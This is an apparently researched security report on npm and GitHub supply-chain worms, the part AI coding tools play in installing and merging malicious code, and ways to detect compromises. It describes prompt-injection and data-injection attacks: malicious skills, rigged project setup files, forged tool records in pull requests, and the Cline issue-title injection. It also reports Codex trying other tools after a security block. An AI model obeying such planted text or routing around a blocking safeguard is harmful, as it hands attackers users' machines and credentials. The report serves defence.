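The attack began at about 12:45 pm UTC on 10 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud*. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Aikido found 4,837 compromised accounts. The attacker used these accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories and test whether the stolen credentials allowed changes to the code. About one in six of these repositories belonged to someone other than the account's owner, usually a colleague or an organisation.

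TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the malware ran and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 repositories. That is about 3% of those tested. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives higher figures, about 66,500 pull requests and 1,970 confirmed cases, but the same percentage. The attack was still under way, and these counts cover only public repositories.

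The attacker infected few packages. One project's automated release process published an infected version of a package on Packagist, the main registry for the programming language PHP. Another project released two infected versions of a module for the language Go, but the malicious code was in a pipeline file that Go does not run when it builds the module. About 50 of the hijacked accounts appear to belong to people who publish packages, so the attacker could perhaps have infected more. Aikido thinks the attacker mainly wanted pipeline secrets.

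StepSecurity traced some of the stolen tokens to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting service. Developers who connect their accounts to this app let it act for them on GitHub, and anyone with the app's token can do the same. Accounts affected by GhostAction, an October campaign, were more likely to be hit by wfx-loot, although Aikido attributes the two to different attackers. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker added the malware to pipeline files left over from GhostAction, which the owners had evidently not removed.

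### The waves compared

The table covers the main cases. A dagger marks figures that differ between sources, and a dash means that there is no reliable time.

| Attack | Entry point | Credential abused | Packages or repositories affected | Time to detection |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Probably victims of the Nx attack | npm tokens | Hundreds of packages | — |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Malicious changes to AsyncAPI's repository, and probably others | npm tokens | 796 packages; 14,000 or 26,300 repositories with stolen data† | First alert as the packages began to spread |
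| Mini Shai-Hulud, April 2026 | Infected Bitwarden and SAP releases | npm tokens, for further spread | 5 packages at the start | At most 93 minutes for Bitwarden |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Pull request and shared cache | Pipeline's short-lived identity token | 42 packages at first; 169 npm packages, or over 170 including PyPI, after the spread† | 20 to 30 minutes† |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | GitHub account of keyv's maintainer | GitHub access, then npm tokens | Over 400 or at least 868 packages† | — |
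| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Files added under a maintainer's name | Access to the repository, then its release pipeline | 1 package, 1 version | — |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | Hijacked GitHub accounts | GitHub tokens | 61,764 or about 66,500 repositories tested†; malware ran in 1,835 or 1,970† | Public reports within two days |

Neither package counts nor download totals measure how many people a worm infected. Unit 42 estimated that the packages in the May outbreak had 520 million downloads in total, but most of those were of clean versions. TanStack did not know how many users had installed its malicious releases when it published the postmortem.

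### A reproduction number for package worms

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For a package worm, we can count infected publishers, meaning people or pipelines whose credentials the worm can use to release packages:

**R = packages per infected publisher × installs per hour × hours available × share of installs reaching a new publisher with a usable credential**

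"Installs per hour" is the rate for each package, and "hours available" is how long people can install the infected release. Each round of infections tends to be larger than the last if R is above 1, and the outbreak tends to die out if R is below 1.

Suppose a publisher has one package with 12,000 weekly downloads, or about 71 installs an hour, and one install in 100 reaches a new publisher with a usable credential. In 11 minutes, the package would have about 13 installs, which gives an R of about 0.13. In four hours, it would have about 286, and R would be about 2.9. R passes 1 after 84 minutes.

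The worm can still spread with an R of 0.13. If each of the 13 installs has an independent 1% chance of reaching a new publisher, the chance that at least one does is about 12%. That publisher might maintain a far more popular package.

Defenders have much less time when a publisher has many packages. With 20 packages of the same popularity, R would pass 1 after about four minutes, and with 100 packages after about 50 seconds. These figures exaggerate the effect, because many projects install several packages from the same publisher and infecting the same machine twice doesn't help the worm spread.

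These results depend on several assumptions:

- The share of 1 in 100 is invented for the example. If the true share were 1 in 1,000, R would be only about 0.29 after four hours.
- Every download counts as an install of the infected version. In practice, lock files keep many projects on older versions, and one pipeline may download the same package many times a day.
- Downloads arrive evenly throughout the week, although a release on a weekday afternoon probably reaches more developers than one on a Sunday night.
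- Each successful install reaches a different publisher, and the worm always manages to release that publisher's packages.
- Newly infected publishers have packages as popular as the first one's, and their infected releases stay available for as long.

Some victims do not spread the worm. The TanStack attack on 11 May affected Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, but Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public code or in the production repositories that it delivers to users. This suggests that the attack on Grafana did not lead to more infected packages.

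The TanStack outbreak reached many other publishers within a day, so the worm could spread under real conditions. But we cannot calculate R from it, because the published reports do not record which victim infected which. For example, the worm might have infected UiPath's 57 packages using a single stolen credential.

The time in the formula runs until people can no longer install the infected release, which may be long after someone detects it. If a scanner raises an alarm after 11 minutes but npm takes four hours to remove the package, R in the example is still 2.9, unless the alarm also blocks installations. Four hours is realistic, since npm took slightly longer to remove the malicious versions of Nx's main package. By the time npm removes the first release, newly infected publishers may have published other infected releases, which defenders have to find and remove separately.

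## How AI coding tools install and approve malicious code

An infected release spreads only when someone installs it, and AI coding tools now do some of the installing. Even when a tool does exactly what its user asked, it may pick a malicious package itself, install one that the project lists, or approve a stranger's change that contains malicious code.

### Choosing a package

When a developer asks an AI tool for a new feature, the model often chooses which packages the code will use. Sometimes it names a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found invented packages in up to 32% of answers from Phi-4-mini, a small general-purpose model, but in at most 4% of answers from two larger coding models.

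The researchers also tested whether an attacker can steer a model's choice of package with a malicious skill. They used five models that anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The skill promoted a package whose name resembled that of Requests, a popular Python library. The researchers then gave the models ordinary programming tasks, some from the question site Stack Overflow, and counted the answers that imported the package or suggested installing it.

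A skill that only recommended the package got models to use it in 2% to 88% of answers, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The researchers then had another model rewrite the added passage over ten rounds, keeping the ideas that worked, which raised the range to between 21% and 100%. The largest Qwen model used the package in at least 62% of answers on every set of tasks, so greater coding ability did not protect it.

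These rates are an upper limit, because the rewriting process optimized the passage only for success, without regard to how suspicious it looked. When the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or obscured it heavily, the success rate fell to zero. A reviewer can therefore list the packages that a skill mentions and check each one, although lighter disguises of the name still worked and could get past a simple text search.

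Automatic scanners were less help, as only two of eight set-ups identified the skills as malicious. One rated them low risk and five found nothing. After the researchers revised one skill using feedback from the two successful scanners, one of those scanners raised no issues and the other called the skill only "suspicious". The revised skill's attack still worked in 66% of answers.

The study did not test commercial tools such as Claude Code, and it counted recommendations, not installations. Some of its test sets also seem small. For one model and set of tasks, all three reported rates are multiples of 1/23, which suggests the test used only 23 prompts.

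### Installing what the project asks for

An existing project usually lists its packages already, so the AI tool only has to install them. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested what happens when an attacker tampers with a project's set-up instructions. They built Python projects with working code and put a trap in each one, usually in its documentation, dependency list or build files. They then asked AI tools, without mentioning security, to read the files, install everything and check that the project worked.

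The experiment covered twelve scenarios and nine pairings of a tool with a model. Claude Code ran three Claude models, Codex ran three OpenAI models, GitHub's Copilot CLI ran two Claude models, and Cursor chose its model automatically. The researchers tested each pairing ten times on most scenarios. For the other five, they used ten packages and ran each three times. They counted an attack as caught only if the tool avoided it or warned about it before installation.

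The table adds up the runs of all nine pairings for six of the attacks.

| What the attacker changed | Runs in which the tools caught it | Weakest and strongest pairing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Package name, with an obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 | 29 and 30 of 30 |
| Package name, with a plausible variant such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 2 and 30 of 30 |
| Source, to an unfamiliar registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
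| Source, to an unfamiliar registry named inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Version, to one with a publicly known flaw | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 for all |
| A program's error message, to recommend a package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 for all |

The tools recognised most wrong package names but rarely flagged a package because of its source. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because the models' training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages, whereas companies routinely add a second registry for legitimate reasons, but they did not test this.

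The weakness matters for Claude Code's auto mode, which by default lets the tool install packages the project already lists, because an attacker who can edit the project can add to that list. The results may not apply directly to auto mode, though, since Bagmar and Saraf describe Claude Code as asking the user to approve commands.

The same model could catch an attack in one tool and miss it in another. On identical projects, Claude Opus 4.8 caught a malicious registry at a local address in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a registry at an outside address in all ten runs in Copilot CLI, but in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to Copilot's built-in security instructions. But the tools differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which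 differences caused these results.

In the four tests that used ten substituted names each, the tools installed the wrong package in 91 runs and pointed out the problem only afterwards in 68 of them. By then, a malicious install script would already have run. A late warning is more useful when a version has a known flaw but isn't malicious, because the developer can still replace it before anyone exploits the flaw.

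The models often failed to catch threats they were able to recognize. In one test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time when asked for a quick security review. Advance instructions also helped, but only against the danger they named. Instructions to check package sources raised the Codex models' detection of the registry in the dependency list from 0% to as much as 93%, but the models still installed the flawed version every time.

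An ordinary program can make these checks without relying on the model. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code that checks package names, sources and known flaws before an installation starts. It stopped ten of eleven attacks, but they had designed it for those attacks, and some installation methods bypass it.

The scenarios also leave out infected releases like those the worms published, which had the right name and came from the official registry. A tool that checked the name and registry perfectly could still have installed them.

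### Reviewing and merging a change

Developers also ask AI tools to review pull requests and merge the ones that pass, which adds the changes to the project. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to merge a malicious change without reading its code. The attacker's description of the change included text that imitated the tool's record of its work. The model took this as evidence that it had already fetched the code, so it reviewed a harmless version the attacker had made up.

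This differs from ordinary prompt injection because the planted text does not have to contain instructions. The model continues the user's task using false information, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may find none.

By default, all three tools asked the user for approval before merging, but the explanation they displayed repeated the model's mistake, so the merge looked safe. A developer who opened the pull request on GitHub would have seen the real code, but then the tool would have saved them little work.

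Choi and colleagues present the merge as a proof of concept and report no success rate for it. They measured the underlying technique in simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and office software. GPT-5.2 accepted the false data in 49% of 108 attacks, whereas conventional prompt injection succeeded in 0.2% of cases. A widely available filter detected none of the 108 attacks. The strictest defence stopped them all, but the agent then completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

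These figures show that a model can resist planted instructions without resisting planted data. They do not measure how often a malicious pull request would get through. An attacker also needs to know how the tool formats its records, and the researchers had to extract this information from the models, which may not always work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

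If merging a change starts the release pipeline, as it did at TanStack, an AI tool that merges a single malicious change could send it straight into the next release and infect the package's users.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Some projects run an AI agent inside the build pipeline, where it handles text from strangers with no developer watching. One such agent contributed to an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool.

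On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent that used Claude to sort issues (the bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub). According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore get the agent to run code in the pipeline by writing instructions in an issue's title.

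Khan, the security researcher who discovered this attack, describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). He tried it on a copy of the repository, and the agent followed his planted instructions in every attempt. He reported the problem privately on 1 January but got no useful reply, despite sending several reminders. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

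By then, someone else had tried the attack on the real repository. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January with similar instructions in its title. The person who posted the issue had probably found the instructions in Khan's test copy, which was public at the time. From 31 January, Cline's nightly release pipeline failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a tampered cache.

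Khan considered the agent the most obvious way in, but he was not certain. The recovered issue makes that route much more likely, although it shows only the attempt, not how the agent responded.

The agent did not have access to the publishing credentials, so the attacker had to exploit weaknesses unrelated to AI to reach them. The agent's job shared a cache with the nightly release pipeline, the same weakness that TanStack's attackers exploited three months later. Cline's nightly npm token was long-lived, and it could publish regular releases because nightly and regular releases used the same package.

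Cline tried to revoke the token on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. Staff checked their work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

On 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It added only a new version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw, an AI agent users had not asked for. Cline found no malicious code.

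According to the AI Incident Database, StepSecurity flagged the release at 11:40 am UTC, 14 minutes after its publication. But the release remained the current version for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads, which is close to the number expected in eight hours from Cline's usual 90,000 downloads a week. Although the title refers to machines, the estimate is of downloads.

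The AI agent let a stranger run code in the pipeline by writing a sentence. Nx's check of pull request titles had a similar flaw, although it did not use AI. Ordinary code can avoid that flaw, but a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so the safer remedy is to stop the agent from running commands. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Even with the agent in place, the thief could not have published anything on 17 February if Cline had deleted the right token eight days earlier.

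### Do AI tools make matters worse than people do?

One argument against AI tools is that they install packages quickly. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites a finding by the security vendor Bloom Security that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. If these installations are in addition to those people would have made anyway, they raise a worm's reproduction number. But the article gives no comparable count for people, so we don't know how many are additional.

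AI tools may also fail to pass on warnings that a person would see. After npm installs a package with a known flaw, it prints a notice. Bagmar and Saraf tested whether AI tools relay this notice, using 20 flawed packages. Claude Opus 4.8 relayed it every time, but GPT-5.5 did so only once.

People seldom inspect packages either. Bagmar and Saraf cite research finding that developers judge packages by reputation and do not read the code. They also cite an experiment by Tschacher that recorded 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks. AI tools almost never installed a misspelled package when the misspelling was obvious, so they may reduce this risk.

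AI coding agents also seem cautious about adding packages to a project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of pull requests written by AI agents add a new library. This is compatible with Bloom's high numbers, because an agent may install a project's existing packages many times without changing its dependency list.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of coding agents and people. It covers 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. In most of these cases, a corrected version was already available.

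The ranking reverses if we count by pull request. The study's totals work out to about three flawed versions per 100 pull requests for agents and about ten for people, because people's pull requests changed many more packages. Singla and colleagues also warn that the agents and the people may have been working on different tasks.

A flawed version is also different from a malicious one. The agents' flawed choices more often needed a major upgrade to fix (37% against 13%), which suggests that agents tend to pick older versions. Older versions don't contain malware that an attacker adds to a new release, so this habit could offer some protection against a worm, though the study did not test that.

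AI coding tools differ widely in how often they leave credentials in code, where a thief can find them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found signs of exposed credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2% of people's. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for Codex and Cursor.

To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and AI tools the same malicious projects to set up. None of these studies did so, and Bagmar and Saraf list such an experiment as future work.

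## Behaviour that indicates a compromise

Malware in an infected package has to start programs, open files and contact outside services to steal anything, whether a person or an AI tool installed the package. Monitoring software on the developer's machine can log these actions. GitHub keeps an audit log of what members do in an organisation's repositories, cloud providers log requests to their services, and package registries list the time of every release.

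Almost everything malware does in these places also has a harmless explanation. The table lists each behavioural signature with an incident in which it occurred and ordinary activity that can look the same.

| Behaviour | Log that shows it | Incident | Harmless activity that looks the same |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A package installation starts an AI tool | Process log | Nx, August 2025 | A project's set-up script that uses an AI tool |
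| An AI tool starts without a user and with approvals switched off | Process log; the tool's session record | Nx, August 2025 | An automated job in an isolated container |
| One process reads many unrelated credential stores | File log | Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | A backup, or a security team's search for exposed keys |
| Another program edits an AI tool's settings | File log | SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | An update or a new editor extension |
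| An installation fetches a new language runtime | Process and network logs | Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | A project that uses that runtime |
| Unexpected public repositories appear | The account's list of repositories; public records of GitHub activity | Nx, August 2025 | A developer who publishes a side project |
| One account clones many repositories quickly | GitHub audit log | Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | A developer who sets up a new laptop |
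| A release appears outside the usual pipeline | The registry's release list, compared with the pipeline's runs | Nx, August 2025 | A maintainer who publishes an urgent fix by hand |

### Programs and what started them

A process is a running program. When one process starts another, monitoring software can record both, along with the user account, the time and the options the new program received. An analyst can then trace a suspicious program back to whatever started it.

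With AI tools, it matters which program in this chain started which. In ordinary use, the AI tool starts the package manager, perhaps because the user asked it to set up a project. In the Nx attack, the package manager ran an install script that started the AI tool. A plain list of the programs that ran would look much the same in both cases. If Claude Code itself had installed the malicious Nx release, it could appear in the chain twice, once above the package manager and once below it.

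The Nx malware also switched off the AI tools' approval prompts. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026) is a detection rule, a condition that monitoring software checks against its logs. It raises an alert when Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot or OpenCode starts with these prompts switched off. The rule does not cover Amazon Q, the third tool that the Nx malware tried to use, so a company that uses Amazon Q would have to add it.

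The rule does not check what started the tool, so it raises the same alert whether a developer or an install script selected this mode. Elastic advises analysts to find out whether the session was intentional, then to examine the programs it started and any recent changes to the tool's settings.

Npm already needs Node.js, a runtime (a program that executes code) for JavaScript, so a package has little obvious reason to bring another. Shai-Hulud 2.0 nevertheless ran its main code in a different runtime, Bun, and Datadog Security Labs think it did so to avoid monitoring designed for Node.js. According to Microsoft, the install script downloaded Bun only if the machine did not already have it, so a defender watching only for the download would have found nothing on machines that did. Securonix's *Bun runtime spawned during npm package installation* describes a rule that detects when an installation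 starts Bun, whether or not Bun was already on the machine.

### Credential files and settings files

Most programs open only the credentials they need. Amazon's command-line tool opens Amazon's credentials file, and a browser opens its own password store. A process that opens both, along with an npm token and a cryptocurrency wallet, is probably collecting credentials, because few tasks need all four. Counting the kinds of credential store a process opens is more informative than counting file opens, since one program may open its own credentials file hundreds of times a day.

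Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is a simpler rule that raises an alert when an AI tool opens, creates or changes even one file on a list of sensitive names. It leaves the analyst to check whether the tool went through several stores in a row. The rule's description mentions SSH keys, but its list omits the usual names for private SSH keys, as well as npm's settings file and ".env" files. On Linux, which many build pipelines use, the rule works only when the tool creates a file, because the monitoring software does not yet report reads.

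The rule also depends on the name of the process that accesses the file. When an AI tool runs a shell command to print a file, a separate program may read it. In the Nx attack, ordinary code read the files. An analyst needs the chain of processes to connect such a read to the AI tool.

When a settings file changes, the main question is which program changed it. Claude Code often writes to its own settings folder, whereas an install script rarely has a reason to. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* rule raises an alert when a program changes an AI tool's settings for the first time within a set period. It has a long list of exceptions for logs, temporary files and other things that AI tools constantly rewrite. An update can still set it off, as can Git when a developer downloads a project that contains such settings.

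A hijacked tool can also change its own settings, as Claude Code did in some of Forever Security's tests. The change then comes from the expected program, so the program's name doesn't help identify the compromise. In this case, Elastic recommends checking the user's recent requests to the tool and the new settings. An MCP server that nobody on the team recognises is suspicious whichever program added it.

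### Network connections

A package installation normally connects to the registry and perhaps a few download sites. Shai-Hulud 2.0 also connected to GitHub and cloud metadata services, but a defender can recognise this only in a log that records which program made each connection.

The order of requests to the registry can also reveal a worm, which checks a stolen token, then looks up the maintainer's packages and republishes them. A maintainer's release script may make some of the same requests, but a maintainer has little reason to repeat them for up to 100 packages at once. The registry's operator can see all these requests, but a company can see them only if its network equipment decrypts the traffic.

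Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* (2025) covers AI tools that encode or compress data and then connect to an outside address. Elastic considers this rare in legitimate work, but that seems doubtful for coding tools, which do the same when they package a finished application and upload it to a server. An investigator would have to check the destination and the contents to distinguish theft from a legitimate upload.

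### GitHub accounts and package registries

An attacker who has copied a token can use it from their own computer, which leaves evidence in the account the token opens but not on the victim's machine. Wiz recommends searching GitHub's audit log for new repositories, repositories changed from private to public, and one user cloning many repositories in a short time. After the Nx attack, victims could also look for entries showing that GitHub staff had revoked a member's credential.

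Elastic has rules for two of these signs. *GitHub Private Repository Turned Public* raises an alert when someone makes a private repository public. *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User* has a threshold of 25 clones by one user. A company with hundreds of small repositories may need a higher threshold, because a new employee could clone more than 25 on their first morning.

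Shai-Hulud 2.0 left another sign on GitHub by registering infected machines as self-hosted runners, which are user-owned machines that run pipeline jobs for GitHub. This gave the attacker a way to run further commands on them, though Datadog did not think the attacker had used it by 25 November 2025. Companies do set up their own runners, but seldom on a developer's laptop, so this sign is fairly easy to check against a list of approved runners.

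Maintainers can compare each release on the registry with the pipeline run that should have produced it. The malicious Nx releases had no such run. The malicious TanStack releases came from real runs, but neither run reached the publishing step, so a check for that step would have exposed the mismatch. The comparison has to happen soon after the release, since people start installing it at once.

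### Why sequences say more than single events

Suppose a company's developers and pipelines install packages 10,000 times a day, and one of those installations is malicious. If 1% of the harmless installations download a runtime, an alert for that behaviour produces about 100 false alarms a day. If 1% are followed by reads of several credential stores, an alert for those reads produces about 100 more. If the two behaviours are independent, only about one harmless installation a day shows both. An alert that requires both therefore leaves the team about two cases to examine, the attack and one false alarm, instead of about 200.

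These percentages are invented, and real behaviours are not fully independent. For example, a script that sets up a new laptop might install a runtime and test all the developer's credentials within a few minutes. A sequence helps detection most when a single legitimate task would rarely include all its steps.

Elastic's *Node.js Pre or Post-Install Script Execution* detects a Node.js installation followed within ten seconds by the same Node.js process starting another program. This matches install scripts in general, including the many that compile a harmless component, so the rule works better as the first step in a longer sequence than as an alarm.

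If Securonix's Bun rule goes off and a second, related rule follows on the same machine within five minutes, the company calls this "near-certain confirmation" of Mini Shai-Hulud. That is the vendor's own judgement, and it applies to only one malware family.

Some sequences of actions have become less reliable signs of a compromise since AI coding tools became common. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes a Codex session that tried to download Python's installer with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. After Sophos' software blocked the attempt, Codex tried several variations, then switched to a second Windows tool that attackers also often misuse. Defenders used to take that persistence as a sign of a human attacker at the keyboard. An analyst who looked only at the blocked attempts could easily have misread them, but the download address was Python's official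 site, which pointed to a harmless explanation.

### One infection, from installation to cloned repositories

Trigger.dev, a software company, published a detailed timeline of how Shai-Hulud 2.0 reached it in November 2025. An engineer in Germany installed the packages for an experimental project, and one of them contained the worm. The table adds the log where a defender could find each step. Times are in UTC.

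| Time | Step | Log that can hold it | Link to the previous step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 24 November, about 20:27 | The engineer installs packages | Process log; history of typed commands | — |
| Soon after | The install script starts Bun, which runs a secret scanner | Process log | Each process names the one that started it |
| Soon after | The scanner reads files that contain credentials | File log, if it records reads | Same process |
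| Not published | Public repositories with random names appear in the engineer's GitHub account | The account itself; public records of GitHub activity | Same person, under a different user name |
| From 22:36 | Someone clones 73 repositories in about three minutes | The organisation's GitHub audit log | Same GitHub account |

The first three steps took place on the laptop, where process records can link them. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so monitoring software gives each process its own lasting identifier and records the identifier of its parent. The software has to record the parent when the process starts. Shai-Hulud 2.0 ran Bun in the background and let the installation finish normally, so an analyst who looked at the running programs later might have found nothing linking Bun to the installation.

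The laptop's log identifies the engineer by login name and GitHub's log by GitHub username, so a company needs a list that matches the two names to connect the records. The organisation's audit log does not cover the new repositories because they were in the engineer's personal account. Trigger.dev mentions them when describing the next working day but gives no exact times.

The attacker made the clones from other machines, so no process on the laptop links them to the infection. The only links are the account and the time, and the two events were more than two hours apart. The ten-second window that suits an install script would be too short to connect them, while a one-day window would also include much of the engineer's normal work.

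The account name alone could not separate the engineer from the attacker either. At 09:08 the next morning, the engineer started a pipeline job from Germany, and two minutes later the attacker fetched code from the United States under the same name. Network addresses helped tell them apart. Late on the first evening, the account had cloned repositories from the United States and India at the same time, which one person's travel could not explain. A company VPN can produce a similar pattern, so the addresses need checking against those staff normally use.

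Trigger.dev did not connect these events as they happened. The attacker made 669 clones, and the first burst was almost three times Elastic's threshold of 25. An alert on that burst could have come almost 17 hours before the team noticed anything, at about 15:32 on 25 November, when the attacker began to overwrite code and close pull requests and notifications filled a Slack channel. Once the team understood what was happening, it removed the account from the organisation in about four minutes.

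The reconstruction relied on GitHub's audit log, the engineer's command history and files recovered from the laptop, including the scanner's download and an empty folder where it had unpacked files. The company never found out which package had contained the worm, partly because the engineer may have deleted the experimental project. A process log that recorded the folder of each install script would probably have identified the package.

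In Trigger.dev's Amazon log, the compromised account had made only read requests, which the engineer confirmed were legitimate. But Amazon also warned the company that someone had tried to list and read stored secrets in an old test account that nobody had used for months. Activity in an unused account is a useful sign of compromise because there is little normal work to confuse it with.

### Published rules for AI tools

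Several organisations publish detection rules that defenders can use or adapt. Elastic's rules run in its own monitoring software. Sigma is an open format for rules that users can convert for different products. Falco, an open-source monitoring tool, watches what programs do on a machine.

Some of these rules are meant to cover everything that an AI tool sets off. One from Elastic looks for an AI tool among the ancestors of any process that caused another alert, so it can connect a suspicious program to a coding session several steps earlier. For Falco, Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists data fields that add the coding tool's name and working folder to process and file events. A rule could use these fields to treat reading a file outside the project differently from reading one inside it.

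Falco's developers have also released Prempti, which monitors AI coding agents but so far supports only Claude Code. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, calls this kind of monitoring "new territory" and says developers are still working out suitable default policies.

Elastic also has a rule for stolen accounts, *Github Activity on a Private Repository from an Unusual IP*, which covers the change of network address that occurred in the Trigger.dev incident and cites Trigger.dev's report. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* resembles Elastic's rule for switched-off approvals, but covers only Claude Code and Gemini CLI on Linux. Gasparini's *TanStack Supply-Chain Attack Execution Indicators* (2026) is a Sigma rule for the malware of May 2026.

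| Publisher | What sets off the rule | What the publisher says about false alarms |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Elastic | An AI tool starts with approvals switched off | Noise: high |
| Elastic | An AI tool opens, creates or changes a sensitive file | Noise: medium |
| Elastic | An unfamiliar program changes an AI tool's settings | Noise: medium |
| Elastic | An installation by Node.js starts another program | Noise: medium |
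| Elastic | Someone uses a private repository from an unusual address | Noise: high |
| Splunk | Claude Code or Gemini CLI starts with approvals switched off | Administrators may do this legitimately |
| Gasparini | A program runs one of two files from the May 2026 attacks | False alarms "unlikely" |

The last column contains labels and expectations, not measured error rates. Splunk reports that its rule passes tests on recorded data. This shows that the rule recognises the recorded behaviour, but not how many of a company's developers would trigger it every day. Splunk leaves the rule off by default.

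Sophos comes closer to a measurement, with data from its customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Counted by machine, credential access rules accounted for 56.2% of hits among the rules that blocked activity by AI agents, and rules against running suspicious programs accounted for 28.8%. In one case, which Sophos considers almost certainly harmless, a browser skill used by Claude Code decrypted saved browser data. Sophos did not establish how many of the hits were harmless, so the percentages show which rules AI agents set off but not how often those rules are wrong.

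Sophos would keep some of these rules even where the activity is legitimate, because an AI agent that decrypts saved passwords creates a risk no matter who asked it to. Whether an alert is a false positive therefore depends partly on what a company allows. According to Sigma's rule *New Agent Skills Installation Attempt Via Node.EXE*, a newly installed skill may be normal at a company that permits AI tools but deserves an investigation at one that bans them.

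### How MITRE ATLAS classifies these attacks

Rules from different publishers are easier to compare if they use the same names for the same techniques. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against or through AI systems. Zenity, an AI security company, worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques that concern AI agents.

One of them, MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, covers planted MCP servers and altered permission settings. According to its definition, such changes last beyond a single session and affect every agent that shares the settings. Another D3FEND entry, *Local AI Agent*, describes an attacker who takes control of an agent on the victim's machine and gains whatever access the agent has.

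D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attack techniques to the files, processes and other objects they affect, which can help defenders decide what to monitor. It lists no such objects yet for either of these techniques, so the classification gives defenders a shared name for each technique but no way to detect it.

ATLAS technique names are also broad. Elastic assigns "Modify AI Agent Configuration" both to its rule for changed settings files and to its rule for tools that start with approvals switched off. A company that counts alerts by technique would put a planted MCP server in the same total as a developer who switched off approvals because they were tired of the prompts.

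### Signs that change with each wave

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. Searching for known malicious hashes rarely produces false alarms, but the hashes can go out of date within a single attack. Datadog observed three different hashes for the main malicious file of Shai-Hulud 2.0.

File names change more slowly. Sigma's *Shai-Hulud Malicious Bun Execution* matches the name of the file that Bun ran in November 2025. By May 2026 the malware had a new file name, so Gasparini's rule had to specify that one. Both waves used Bun, so a rule that detects installations starting an unexpected runtime could have covered both unchanged.

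Repository names changed in a similar way. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) notes that fixed names helped investigators find victims of the Nx attack and the first Shai-Hulud wave. Shai-Hulud 2.0 gave its repositories random 18-character names but kept a fixed description, so investigators searched for that instead. Domains are harder to use as signs because malware often uses legitimate ones. Datadog's list of signs for Shai-Hulud 2.0 includes Bun's website, and a company that blocked it would also block developers who use Bun for work.

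Published lists sometimes mix behavioural signs with names that an attacker can easily change. SafeDep's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm Supply Chain Attack Technical Analysis* has a heading for behavioural indicators, but most of the entries under it are such names, including the label on the self-hosted runner. Elsewhere, SafeDep recommends watching for unexpected installations of Bun, which is closer to a behavioural signature.

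Searching for names and hashes is still the quickest way to find past victims of a known wave. Gasparini dated the Sigma rule 12 May 2026, the day after the TanStack attack, and defenders could immediately run it against the previous day's logs. A behavioural rule would have returned more harmless matches, but it could have been in place before the attack began.

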